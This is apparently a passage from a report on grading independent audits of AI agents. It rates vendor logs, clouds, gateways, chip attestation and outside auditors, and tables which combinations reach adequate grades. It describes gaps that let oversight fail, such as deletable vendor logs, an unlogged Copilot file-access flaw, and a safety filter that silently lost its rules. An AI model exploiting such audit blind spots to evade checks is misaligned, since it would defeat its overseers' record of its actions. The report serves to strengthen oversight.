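Most vendor logs deserve a 1 for evidence. OpenAI keeps even its "immutable" ChatGPT logs itself, so an outsider still has to trust OpenAI. It promises only best-effort retention of its API customers' audit logs, according to its *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*. The vendor's copy may not protect the insurer from the company either. According to Anthropic, customers can immediately and permanently delete content through its Compliance API. A company with something to hide could therefore erase its employees' chats before an investigator asked for them.

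**A cloud** that only hosts somebody else's agent gets 2 for control because it is a separate organisation that the company pays. If its own filter let the invoice through, it is reviewing its own work and gets 0. It could raise its components grade to 2 by checking the agent with another vendor's model and separate tools, because the rubric allows a shared cloud at that level. It can't easily reach 3, since the agent's data already runs through its systems. Outside witnesses could raise its evidence grade to 2.

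**A gateway** firm is in much the same position on control and evidence. Its components grade is harder to raise, because the gateway is one of the agent's tools. If it garbles an invoice, the agent and the gateway's own check both work from the garbled version. A company can avoid some of this dependence by running a check itself. Anthropic's inference hooks send prompts to a security server the company chooses, which can refuse them before the model reads them. The company would still depend on Anthropic to forward every prompt the hooks are supposed to cover.

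**Chip makers** give no opinion on the agent, so the first two scales don't apply to them. Their attestation gives another party's audit the best evidence on the scale, but they can't make the auditor more independent of its client or give it a different model.

**An independent auditor** can choose its own tools, and its control grade could rise to 3 if an insurer or regulator appointed and paid it. But it can't improve records that its client has already made, so an auditor working from screenshots and ordinary vendor logs gets at most 1 for evidence. An auditor that runs the same model as the agent gets 0 overall.

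**Witnesses** to a log only confirm that nobody has changed it. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checking that the operator runs a log correctly from checking that the log's entries are safe to rely on. It warns that people often do only some of these checks and assume they have verified the log.

### Combinations that reach grade 2

No candidate reaches grade 2 in its usual role. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest grade 2 on every scale as a provisional minimum for high-risk uses. Several combinations reach it. In the table, "separate tools" means another vendor's model plus a fixed check with its own route to the data.

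| Combination | Control | Components | Evidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's internal auditors, separate tools, attested records | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's internal auditors, separate tools, witnessed log | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Outside auditor, separate tools, ordinary gateway log | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cloud checking another firm's agent with a rival's model and tools, witnessed log | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
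| Outside auditor, separate tools, witnessed log | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Outside auditor, separate tools, attested records | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Auditor that a regulator or insurer appoints and pays, separate tools, attested records | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For most companies, the simplest choice is an outside auditor with separate tools and a witnessed log. The company's gateway can still write the log and enforce the rules, because the auditor is independent and the witnesses protect the record. Attested records would not raise the overall grade unless someone other than the company also appointed and paid the auditor.

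The top evidence grade also made no difference to the detection figures, because detecting the four faults doesn't require it. That grade is meant to catch a provider that invents records before logging them. When Ghanem and Al-Bander added that fault, no audit with less than 3 for evidence could find it. A company therefore needs special chips if it suspects its provider of inventing entries, but not if it fears only a dishonest administrator editing old ones.

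The rubric gives an insurer's auditor full marks for control, but that score is too high once someone files a claim, because the insurer then has its own conflict of interest.

An audit can also earn different grades for different questions. The payment gateway's witnessed log scores 2 for evidence on whether the bank-details rule was on. The same auditor's opinion on which model version answered would score only 1 if it relied on the provider's own records.

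### An intact record of only part of what happened

A record with a high grade for evidence can still be incomplete. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (August 2025), an AI-generated database entry, describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let users reach sensitive files without leaving an entry in the audit log. Outside witnesses would still have signed the incomplete log. Microsoft fixed the flaw but didn't notify customers, who had no reason to suspect a gap.

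Ghanem and Al-Bander decided against adding completeness to the evidence scale. Somebody can tamper with a complete record, and an enclave can sign an incomplete one, so completeness isn't a higher level of the same property. Auditors would report separately how many important records carry a statement of scope. If a record has no such statement, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed.

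The statement also has to be current. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* reports that in August 2026 the company added transcripts from two of its agents to the records customers can export. An auditor comparing exports from July and September might mistake the new transcripts for a sudden rise in the use of agents.

Even a correct list of components can mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a safety filter that had silently failed to load most of its rules. Its name and version were right, so attesting the package alone would not have revealed the problem. They therefore want auditors to record the rules in force while the agent runs. If the purchasing agent's filter had failed the same way, the insurer could have received a genuine report naming the correct filter on a day when the filter wasn't checking bank details.
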